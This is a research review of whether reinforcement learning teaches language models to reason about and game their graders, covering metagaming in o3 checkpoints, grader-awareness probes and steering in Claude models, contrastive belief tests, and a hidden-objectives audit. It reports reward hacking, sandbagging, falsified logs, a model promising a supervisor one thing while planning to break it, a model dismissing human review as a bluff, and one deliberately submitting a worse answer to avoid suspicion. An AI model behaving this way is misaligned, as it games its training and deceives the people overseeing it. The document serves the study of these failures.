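Liu, Harrington and colleagues gained little from simply averaging two judges' scores. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, a policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.338, and one trained on the average of the two judges scored 0.307. Discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.347. But the benefit varied erratically with the threshold for disagreement. On a smaller set of prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the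 filter removed 2 percent of answers, 0.330 at 5 percent and 0.301 at 9 percent. These jumps suggest that chance differences between training runs are large, so the filter's benefit is uncertain.

The researchers also warn that the filter can discard an answer because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. The policy then learns nothing from the better verdict.

Developers can also vary a single judge's instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training models that use software tools, draws the judge's prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't fit one fixed prompt. The other experiments give mixed evidence on how much this would help. Su replaced GPT-4o's long grading prompt with a five-line one and never saw the exploit again, though it had appeared in only one run before. The deception that Liu and colleagues found still worked when they changed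 the format, content and structure of the judge's prompt.

Rotation also works only if the policy can't predict which judge will score it. But developers often have practical reasons to assign judges by subject, such as using a medical model for health questions and a cheaper general model for everything else. The policy can then infer the judge from the prompt and again gain from learning what each judge rewards.

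## Whether reinforcement learning makes models reason about graders

Scores and answer styles show what a policy does to satisfy a judge, but not whether it represents the judge as it does so. OpenAI and Anthropic have looked for representations of the judge in the chain of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer. Anthropic has also looked in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

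### Metagaming in o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a capabilities-focused part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They gave tasks to copies of the model saved at successive points in the run (checkpoints), and an automated monitor checked each chain of thought for metagaming, such as a remark about how the task would be scored. A transcript could count as metagaming even if the model was wrong about what the grader would reward, or never concluded whether it was in training, in a test or in real use.

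The researchers had first noticed a narrower kind of remark, that a task looks like an alignment test. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts with such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, which were internal sets of hard engineering problems, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broad sense rose on both kinds of test, so the rise in remarks about alignment tests can't explain the whole increase.

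Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise either, though it does give a model more chances to mention a grader. In a test called Log Falsification, which puts the model under pressure to falsify records that exceed a required limit, the share of transcripts with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning per transcript stayed about the same.

The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be observing or scoring it. Early in the run it rarely used these words, and when it did, they less often referred to anything outside the story. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only through extensive manual reading, so a simple search for words like "grader" would have missed part of the increase. The model's actions changed too, and it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

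The reasoning depended on the incentives in the task. In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform, so the model didn't simply learn to comment on evaluations whenever a prompt mentioned one.

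In a public discussion of the study, one of the researchers said that metagaming was common on coding tasks such as fixing the bugs in a codebase, where the model often reasoned about what hidden tests would check. The model hardly ever did this on very simple programming problems or single open-ended questions about AI research. As a rule of thumb, the researcher expected metagaming wherever it would have been useful to a model trained only on capability tasks with rewards for outcomes.

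Counts of written reasoning probably miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues, who ran their contrastive belief test on checkpoints from the same run, also examined transcripts from tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. The narrow ranges suggest that neither rate changed much between checkpoints, so the growth on the tests above may not extend to every kind of task.

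### Growth without frequent exploits

Over the same stretch of training, the researchers observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking across all the training environments, though they give no figure. This suggests that frequent cheating of graders did not drive the growth in metagaming, because the researchers should then have seen many successful exploits.

Reasoning about a grader can also raise reward through honest work. Suppose that exploits succeed in one answer in a thousand and each earns the full reward of 1, raising the average reward by 0.001. Suppose also that considering what the hidden tests might check leads the policy to handle empty files, and that this raises its pass rate from 50 to 52 percent. The average reward then rises by 0.02, twenty times as much as from the exploits. In this hypothetical case, training could reinforce thoughts about the grader while almost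 every rewarded answer is acceptable.

Metagaming could also have spread without causing any of the reward, if the policy tended to mention hidden tests while checking its work carefully. One researcher reported that metagaming was associated with higher reward late in the run, which fits this explanation as well as the previous one. The finding covers only the exploits that the researchers observed, so others may have escaped detection.

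The growth doesn't seem to be a side effect of the model becoming generally malicious. The model often took misaligned actions on many of the alignment tests, but on the test the researchers examined most closely for signs of malice, the rate ended about where it began. They also found no transcripts in which the model adopted the kind of villainous persona that other researchers have seen in models trained on bad behavior. In its reasoning, the model often tried to work out what a task really required, and frequently got it wrong.

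### What later training removed

OpenAI released o3 only after further training, including training for safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released model with the late checkpoint on several alignment tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Change in misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not stated |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | From 95.2% to 0.7% |
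| Sandbagging, with no assigned goal | 23.5% | 54.5% | From 1.7% to 10.8% |

The Impossible Coding Task gives the model an unsolvable software problem and checks whether it claims to have solved it. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming.

The researchers offer two explanations for why the model wrote less about the grader in its reasoning in Log Falsification. It may have learned to keep honest records for the reasons its developers intended, and so stopped reasoning about the grader, or it may have learned not to write that reasoning down. The fall in misaligned actions is consistent with both explanations, because a model that silently predicts that the grader rewards honest records will also keep honest records. The other two tests make it unlikely that later training completely removed the tendency to reason about the grader. In another experiment, further capabilities training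 made models reason more about the reward process even though they had already had safety training.

Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers manually confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The two figures aren't comparable. Both come from ordinary traffic, where a model seldom faces a conflict between a task and its grader, and both exclude any reasoning the models didn't write out.

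### An instruction against a reward hint

Elaborate scenarios make it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the grader or to doubts about whether the scenario is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, by members of the same team, therefore describes a minimal test. An instruction tells the model what kind of number to output, but a hint in the prompt implies that odd numbers earn the reward. The "gaming rate" is the share of trials in which the model follows the hint and gives an odd number. The researchers compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3.

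The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two across different wordings of the instructions. To test whether the model followed the hint just because it was conspicuous, the researchers changed the name of the reward field. They found that the behavior depended on what the name meant. When the field was called "score" or "grade," the model followed the hint more and more often as training went on, but it didn't follow the hint when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss."

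The researchers also hid the hint in a programming language known for being nearly unreadable. The decoded hint sets the reward to the remainder when the number is divided by two, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. By the end of the run, the model could work this out entirely in its reasoning, and it still acted on the hint.

Warnings had limited effect on the late checkpoint, which still followed the hint in some trials after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. It responded somewhat to the stated audit rate but sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain. When told that a person would review the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because there would be too much data to read.

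The model often chose the stated reward over the stated task, which is evidence of reward-channel focus in a narrow setting. But because the prompt states the reward rule, the result provides little evidence about whether a policy can learn a judge's unstated preferences. The researchers also warn against taking the gaming rate literally, because the model goes back and forth over many interpretations of the prompt and the rate mainly reflects which one it tends to settle on.

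Commenters disagreed about what motive the behavior implies. One argued that only a model close to a terminal reward-seeker would take such obvious bait, because a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid exposing itself. One of the researchers replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from exposure. The researcher added that its long, convoluted reasoning fits almost any account of its motives. They also disagreed about why the released o3 showed the behavior less often. The commenter thought the drop came mostly from a real change in the model, while the researcher thought o3 had partly learned to recognize traps.

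### Unwritten awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports two searches for reasoning about graders during training. In the first, an automated review summarized several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. In roughly 0.1 percent of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that diverged from the task's stated purpose. For instance, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or worked out a scoring formula from a baseline score and optimized for it.

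In one example from early training, the model had to define a group of visitors in a web analytics tool and could identify their goal by name or by number. It reasoned that either would work, wondered whether the choice mattered to "the grader," and picked the name because it was more readable and easier to defend. The choice was harmless and may have suited the user too, but nothing in the prompt clearly said that anyone was grading the work. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such overt reasoning in the final model.

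For the second search, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into short verbal descriptions. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, took activations at 50 random tokens in each, and had a Claude model judge whether any description reflected reasoning about a grader or rubric. About 5 percent of episodes showed signs of such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A further check classed 0.5 percent of all episodes as exploitative, meaning that the model seemed to adapt its behavior to game the grader. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

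The 5 percent figure is very uncertain because it rests on so few tokens. Suppose a single flagged token is enough to flag an episode. If the tool and the classifier together wrongly flag one token in a thousand, the share of episodes they flag by mistake is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

which is almost the whole result. Sampling can also miss real cases. If a model thinks about its grader on 1 percent of an episode's tokens, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time. Anthropic has some confidence from other experiments that the tool isn't just inventing the awareness, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

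The figures don't show that the model acted on most of these thoughts. A model may note in passing that someone will probably grade its code, then write the same code it would have written anyway. To find out whether this awareness affects behavior, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behavior changes.

### Steering against awareness of the grader

Anthropic did this experiment with a version of Claude Fable 5 and described it in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. The version tested differed from the released model in ways that Anthropic says could change the results.

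The researchers first sorted the model's coding environments by the risk that it would exploit a model grader. Signs of grader awareness were much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was passive, meaning that the model just believed a grader existed. In the high-risk environments, all three measures of awareness rose during training: passive awareness in the activations, exploitative awareness in the activations, and references in the written reasoning to guidelines that didn't exist. The written measure flagged far fewer episodes than the activation measures did.

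To change the awareness, the researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of short prompts. One prompt was "The Assistant is writing code:" and the other added that the code was for a training environment and would be graded. Subtracting the first set of activations from the second gives a direction, g, that roughly represents the added idea. While the model worked on a task, the researchers pushed its activations h away from that idea:

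h′ = h − α × g

Here α sets the strength of the push, and the researchers kept it low enough that the model's output quality barely dropped. They built two more directions from prompts in which the assistant exploits a model judge, one of which mentions a style that exploits the judge. As a control, they used a pair of sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station.

Steering the model against grader awareness made it less likely to describe minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. The part of its reward that came from graded behavior also fell, most of all with the most specifically targeted steering direction. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions, with less effect on their content or approach.

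Of the findings from these training runs, this is the most direct evidence on whether modeling the grader increases reward. Metagaming can become more common even if it contributes nothing to reward, but here the researchers weakened a representation of the grader while keeping the tasks and grading the same, and the reward dropped. In Meinke's toy model, reasoning about the grader spreads only while it earns more reward than habits do, and the drop is a rough estimate of that difference. Weakening the representation affected habits such as adding a few unnecessary remarks about good conduct to code. Code with such remarks is still acceptable, so the model seems to have gained reward by choosing among acceptable ways of presenting its work rather than through exploits.

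The drop in reward doesn't prove that the model was predicting what its judge would reward. A direction built from prompts about a style that exploits a judge may partly represent the style itself. Pushing against that direction could then suppress the remarks directly, so a model that made them only out of habit would also lose reward. This objection applies less to the direction built from prompts that mention only training and grading, but that direction is also less specific to a model judge.

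Even if the policy does represent the grader, it might use that representation only as a cue. It could have learned to recognize coding tasks that someone will grade, and to make its remarks whenever it recognizes one. Weakening that recognition would then stop the remarks and lower the reward, even if the policy never estimated what the judge would think of them. The split-personas account describes this kind of context-specific habit, and the mostly passive awareness in the activations fits it well.

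A drop in reward also shows only what the trained policy relies on. If the judge rewarded the remarks in every case, a policy that always made them would have earned the same reward.

Anthropic's other tests also suggest that context matters. Researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's request and adding parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The remarks became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the remarks. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. Anthropic concludes that the awareness has mostly superficial effects and isn't a concern for the model's alignment, though too much of it could make behavior in training a poor guide to behavior in use.

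### What rewards these models received

None of these findings compares judged rewards with verifiable ones, and the companies have published very little about the graders in these runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe o3's run only as focused on capabilities. The researcher's rule of thumb about rewards for outcomes suggests that graders scored finished work, but either a test suite or a model with a reference answer can do that. Højmark and colleagues presented the grader in their fictional documents as part of a system for verifiable rewards, but they chose this to make the documents believable to the model, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI used.

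Anthropic discloses slightly more about Fable 5. In some of its coding environments, a model graded its behavior to determine rewards, and awareness was concentrated in these environments. But Anthropic doesn't say what share of training they made up or describe the judges and rubrics. The training section of Opus 4.8's card covers data sources and the general aims of fine-tuning, but not the mix of graders. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about hidden tests, but its guesses could be wrong, so they aren't evidence of how Anthropic scored it.

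An overall rate can't distinguish the two kinds of reward when the mix is unknown. Let w be the share of episodes with a model judge, J the rate of grader awareness in those episodes, and P the rate in episodes with a program. The overall rate is

w × J + (1 − w) × P

An overall rate of grader awareness, such as the 5 percent in Opus 4.8, doesn't show the separate rates under judges and programs, or what share of episodes judges graded. If judges graded half the episodes, the rate could be 10 percent under judges and zero under programs, the reverse, or 5 percent under both. If judges graded only a fifth of them, it could be as high as 25 percent under judges.

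The contrast between Fable 5's environments comes closer to a comparison, and it favors the view that rewards from judges encourage a model to reason about its grader. But Anthropic sorted the environments by their prompts and objectives and by how easily the model might exploit a judge, so they differ in much more than the type of grader. Anthropic also doesn't say that programs graded all of the low-risk environments, and some may have used judges that were harder to fool.

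A classifier could also count the same kind of reasoning about graders more often when the grader is a model. When a policy considers how a reader will take a summary, it is easy to recognize that it is thinking about a grader, but when it considers whether a function handles an empty list, it looks like ordinary programming, even if the policy does it only because hidden tests usually check for it.

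The evidence from o3 seems to point the other way. Its metagaming was common on coding tasks with tests and nearly absent from open-ended questions, which only a person or a model could grade. But those questions were also short and gave the model little to work out, and the capabilities run may have included few like them. Comparing o3 with Fable 5 doesn't help, because one set of researchers counted written remarks in evaluations and the other measured activations in training.

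Knowing the planned mix of judged and program-graded prompts wouldn't be enough, because the actual mix can differ. In Gnani.AI's run, judged prompts made up more of the training than planned because many program-graded groups ended in ties and dropped out. A single policy also carries what it learns from one task to another. If it learned to think about graders while a judge was scoring its summaries, it may do the same when a program tests its code. A high rate of grader awareness on the coding tasks then wouldn't show what training with program graders alone would have taught it.

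## Whether behavior follows beliefs about the grader

Pushing Claude Fable 5's activations away from grader awareness lowered its reward, but a model that had only learned to recognize graded tasks would have lost reward too. A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behavior follows. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on four checkpoints of o3 and several open-weight models. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a model false beliefs about reward models.

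### Changing a belief without announcing it

The simplest method is to tell the model in its prompt that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks. But a capable model may not believe the claim, or may take it as a sign of a test. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues picked as illustrations, one model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that, and another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The first model would appear to be serving its users, although it was trying to please a grader.

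The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which puts the belief into the model's weights. They described a fictional world in which the belief is true, and a language model turned the description into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under study to predict these documents, as in pretraining. One document, a script for a screencast, claims that solutions with list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) pass 96 percent of code quality checks. The documents describe only what the grader rewards. If they also showed AI models adopting the style, the model could pick it up by imitation.

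Teaching a model only one new belief gives an ambiguous result, because a model that adopts the style the grader favors may think users want it too. Højmark and colleagues point out that the documents used to teach the belief might also make a style more common just by drawing attention to it.

Early experiments with single beliefs couldn't identify the party that a model had learned to please, because the model's behavior changed by about the same amount whichever party it read about. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European regulation that favored list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and it wrote comprehensions.

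### Two copies with opposed beliefs

The contrastive belief test gives the grader an opponent. The researchers train two copies of the same model. The first learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the second learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the result is

gap = R₁ − R₂

R₁ is the share of the first copy's answers that use double quotes, and R₂ is the same share for the second copy. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it follows neither.

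A share that is already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, so the researchers usually convert the shares to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. A simple model on this scale shows what the test measures. Suppose a belief about the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by g, and a belief about the users' preference shifts them by u. If the log-odds of double quotes would otherwise be b, they are b + g − u in the first copy and b − g + u in the second, so

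gap = 2 × (g − u)

The starting value b cancels out of the gap, as does any general increase in the use of double quotes that comes from reading about them. A model that aims only to please users may still treat the grader's preference as evidence of theirs. But the documents also state the users' preference directly, so the gap stays negative unless the model gives more weight to that evidence than to the direct statement.

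The gap is only a relative measure, so a gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that it gives them equal weight. Partly for this reason, the researchers used four parties: the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They expected EU law to have little influence on coding style, and the gap against a party with almost no influence is close to 2 × g. They tested every pair of parties on three style choices and trained two copies for each combination, for a total of 36 per checkpoint.

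The other two choices were between list comprehensions and loops, and between code that catches errors and code that stops on them. Either option is acceptable in each case, so the test avoids the problem with exploits. The fictional grader is also odd, because the documents place it in a system for verifiable rewards, yet it favors one of two correct styles, as a model judge with a stylistic preference would.

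### Models with a known aim

To check the test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They put the model in a workspace where the three parties wanted conflicting things and told it which one to please. They kept the attempts in which it pleased that party, rewrote its reasoning so that doing so appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the edited attempts. If the test works, each version's gaps should favor the party it was trained to please.

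On short Python tasks, each version favored the side it was trained to please. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version also slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the training moved the gap toward users on all four sets. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

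Training on the documents also weakens what the test is meant to measure. Before this training, the three versions acted for their own party in 67 to 72 percent of held-out conflicts. Afterward, they did so in 37 to 46 percent, still about three times the rate for either of the other two parties. The researchers had to revise their recipe extensively before it gave reliable results. With a new model, they could not tell whether a gap of zero was due to a lack of reward-seeking or a poor setup.

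### A promise to a supervisor

The largest effect in o3 appeared in an honesty test called Broken Promises Coding. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but it gets the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

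| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Nearly all of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the one that learned that the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promise against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership, so its honesty is as much a sign of reward-seeking as the other copy's deception.

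The late checkpoint changed its behavior when given new information about the grader, without any further reward. The reward-seeking summarizer described earlier would do the same, but a model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have kept finishing them. This is the strongest evidence against the view that reinforcement learning leaves only habits, though it comes from tasks that look a lot like tests.

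After training on the documents, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint had before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, whatever they believed about the grader. They repeated the experiment on Log Falsification and again found a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

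In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, a late copy recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, and it considered reporting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and it made the promise while planning to break it. So the copy drew on its own expectations about graders as well as on the documents.

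### Coding style over o3's training

The style tests were broader, covering 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to documents about any authority.

The results varied considerably across the sets of tasks. For all three pairings with the grader, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was at least 0.99 on short Python tasks but only 0.60 to 0.81 on Agentic Coding, a set of programming exercises that the model works through with tools. On tasks that combine code with a moral dilemma, the probability for the grader against users was 0.17, so that gap probably shrank. Ten of the 14 sets place the code in scenarios that resemble alignment tests, such as deciding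 whether to disable an oversight monitor. The researchers added these because they expected ambiguous scenarios to make models reason more about grading. The increase in routine programming may therefore be smaller than the average.

Better recall of the documents' claims could explain some of the increase. On the ten added sets, the late checkpoint mentioned the claims in about 11 percent of its longest chains of thought, versus about 1 percent for the early checkpoint. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on each of these sets, the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers. Controlling for recall may also remove part of the effect, because a model more inclined to satisfy its grader is also more likely to bring up the grader's preferences in its reasoning.

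A late checkpoint is also better at programming, and graders may be more closely associated with programming than users or executives are. The researchers suggest testing the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but haven't done so.

The model might also follow the grader out of obedience to OpenAI. In early attempts to make gpt-oss-120b please users, the model sometimes reasoned that OpenAI's policies outrank a user's wishes. Since the fictional grader belongs to OpenAI, this could explain why a model sides with the grader over users. It explains less well why the late o3 checkpoint sides with the grader over OpenAI's leadership.

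These results all come from a single training run, before any safety training, so they don't show how reward-seeking the released o3 is. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would reliably remove reward-seeking, because it might only teach the model what graders reward in particular settings. They cite their earlier work, in which training against scheming generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

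### After training on tests that could be cheated

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

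The documents did not mention test files, and a narrow habit of editing them would not make a model choose the grader's preferred way of building lists. The training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b to satisfy graders more generally. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had picked up cheating less strongly. Another possible reason is that the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company may not treat as its own.

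This is direct evidence that training on verifiable rewards can increase reward-seeking. But the training also rewarded cheating, and the researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same tasks with test files it couldn't edit, so the result doesn't separate the effect of grading by a program from the effect of rewarding exploits. They also didn't train a comparison model against a model judge.

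### A model taught what reward models like

The closest evidence on learned judges comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, then challenged four teams to discover this hidden aim.

The researchers began with more than 520,000 synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases in the reward models used across the industry. These included favoring recipes with chocolate and answers that give the population of any country they mention. The documents stressed that users don't share these preferences.

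The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first by imitating examples and then through 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the second stage, another Claude model checked each answer for the 47 biases, and the reward rose when it found them. The training never deliberately rewarded the remaining five, which included naming a color in Spanish-language answers and ending a poem with extra rhymes about the poem itself. The table gives the share of suitable answers in which the model exploited a bias:

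| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model put color words in its Spanish answers, which learning 47 separate habits would not explain. It seems to have connected the rewarded behavior with what it had read about reward models, then started catering to their other supposed preferences. When the researchers left out the documents about reward models, use of the held-out biases rose only from 17 to 20 percent.

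A second test introduced new biases in the prompt. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a fondness for the word "riveting," and then answered a question about a different article. Control versions attributed the same preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The model adopted the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than to other groups, and this difference grew during training. This resembles a contrastive belief test, except that the belief comes from the prompt and no other party wants the opposite.

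Models that weren't trained on the documents also showed some of this effect, though less on average. Marks and colleagues couldn't explain this but suggest it may be related to a general decline in answer quality. It could also mean that rewarding many odd preferences makes a model somewhat more responsive to reward models, even if nobody has described them to it.

The model's activations also suggest that it models its grader even in ordinary conversation. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable components, revealed two components connected with reward-model biases. One was active at the start of 96 percent of the model's responses to ordinary questions, and the other at the start of 91 percent. Strengthening or weakening components like these changed how likely the model was to write text that exploits a bias, though sometimes in the opposite direction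 from what the researchers expected.

The experiment is closer to ordinary judged rewards than the o3 tests because it involves a learned judge's tastes on dozens of everyday subjects. Many of the resulting answers would be acceptable, though a little strange. But the documents gave the model a list of the judge's tastes, whereas a policy in ordinary training has to infer them from its scores. The argument about judged rewards depends on that inference, and the experiment doesn't test it. The run without documents doesn't test it either, because the biases were arbitrary and the 47 trained ones could not have revealed the other five.

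However, real policies may start with some beliefs about the grader. Research on the biases of model judges is public, and a model pretrained on text reporting that judges favor long answers is somewhat like Haiku after the documents.

The training was artificial in other ways too. The examples for imitation came from a copy of the model instructed to maximize its reward-model score, so they may have conveyed that aim as well as the behavior. A few examples also exploited held-out biases by mistake. Use of the held-out biases still rose when the researchers skipped imitation and used only reinforcement learning after the documents, but that run could reward an answer that happened to exploit both a trained bias and a held-out one. The researchers also left real reward models out of the scoring, because they penalize answers that exploit these biases.

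Part of the training taught the model to hide its aim. The three teams with access to the training data discovered the aim, but a team that could only talk to the model failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. A model's own account of its motives is therefore a poor substitute for changing its beliefs and observing its behavior.

### Where nobody seems to be grading

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on many real reward hacks. The snapshot sought reward within the episode, meaning its current task, but seemed aligned in settings where grading wasn't salient.

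The result fits the split-personas account, in which training attaches different behavior to different contexts. The snapshot may have learned to pursue reward on tasks that look graded and kept its earlier dispositions everywhere else. It might instead care about reward everywhere but have no way to pursue it when it sees no sign of a grader. A model of the second kind would behave well in ordinary conversation only until it believed someone was grading the conversation for something other than good behavior.

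Højmark and colleagues cite a study that found wider effects (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), in which training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Cheating on graded tasks can therefore spread to other behavior, but the Opus 4.8 snapshot suggests that it doesn't always. Both experiments involved exploits, so neither shows how far a policy's behavior would spread if a judge had only favored some acceptable answers over others.

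### From pleasing a judge to pursuing the reward

The worry about judged rewards is that a policy might begin by matching a judge's taste and end up with reward-channel focus, aiming at the reward rather than the task. This would take several steps, and the evidence for them comes from different models and different kinds of graders:

| Step | What a summarizer would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
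| Match the judge's taste | Write confidently because confidence earned reward | Good, from policies trained against model judges |
| Represent the grader | Estimate how the judge will score a sentence | Signs in the activations of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and clearer signs in the Haiku model that learned about biases from documents |
| Act on beliefs about the grader | Start hedging on news that the judge prefers it | Good for late o3 and the cheating gpt-oss-120b, with a fictional program as grader, and for the Haiku model |
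| Side with the grader in a conflict | Overstate a finding while knowing that readers want caution | The same tests of o3 and gpt-oss-120b |
| Act on the grading process | Look for the scoring script, or address a line to the judge | Several cases, mostly in coding |
| Pursue reward where no grading is apparent | Try to influence how future summaries will be scored | None from these experiments, and the Opus 4.8 snapshot points the other way |

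No experiment has followed one policy through these steps under an ordinary model judge. Policies trained against model judges clearly learn to match the judge's preferences. The largest gap in the evidence is whether they also act on beliefs about the judge, which researchers have demonstrated only in models with other training, or in one that was first given a list of the judge's supposed biases.

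Siding with the grader in a conflict is already a form of reward-channel focus. In the style tests this makes almost no difference to the user, since the code works either way, while in the promise test the model deceives its supervisor. An increase in siding with the grader on style is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will deceive its supervisor, although the late o3 checkpoint did both.

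Evidence that models act on the grading process is more scattered. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, checkpoints of o3 looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. The early checkpoint did this too, so the training between the two checkpoints can't be the whole cause. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid arousing suspicion with a perfect score.

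This behavior would look different under a model judge. In coding tasks, the grading program is often a file that the policy can read or edit. A model judge usually runs elsewhere, so the policy can influence the judge only through the text it submits. Reward-channel focus would then be persuasion, which is hard to recognize because the same sentence can inform a reader and sway a judge. The Llama policy that learned to justify its refusals may be an example.

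Training also rewards the last steps less readily. Interfering with the grading process earns extra reward only where the model can access that process. Pursuing reward on ungraded tasks earns nothing during training, so that behavior could arise only by generalizing from graded tasks.

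## What experiment would separate judged from verifiable rewards

To find out which kind of reward produces more grader-modeling, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with judged rewards and the other with verifiable rewards, then test what each learned about its grader. Several studies have done this training, but they measured task accuracy, which doesn't reveal grader-modeling.

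### The same tasks under two graders

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a rule compared the policy's answer with the answer key. In others, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters received the correct answer and the policy's answer and reasoning, then scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test problems, averaged over three runs for the trained 0.5B model.

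| Training | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No restraint on the policy | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

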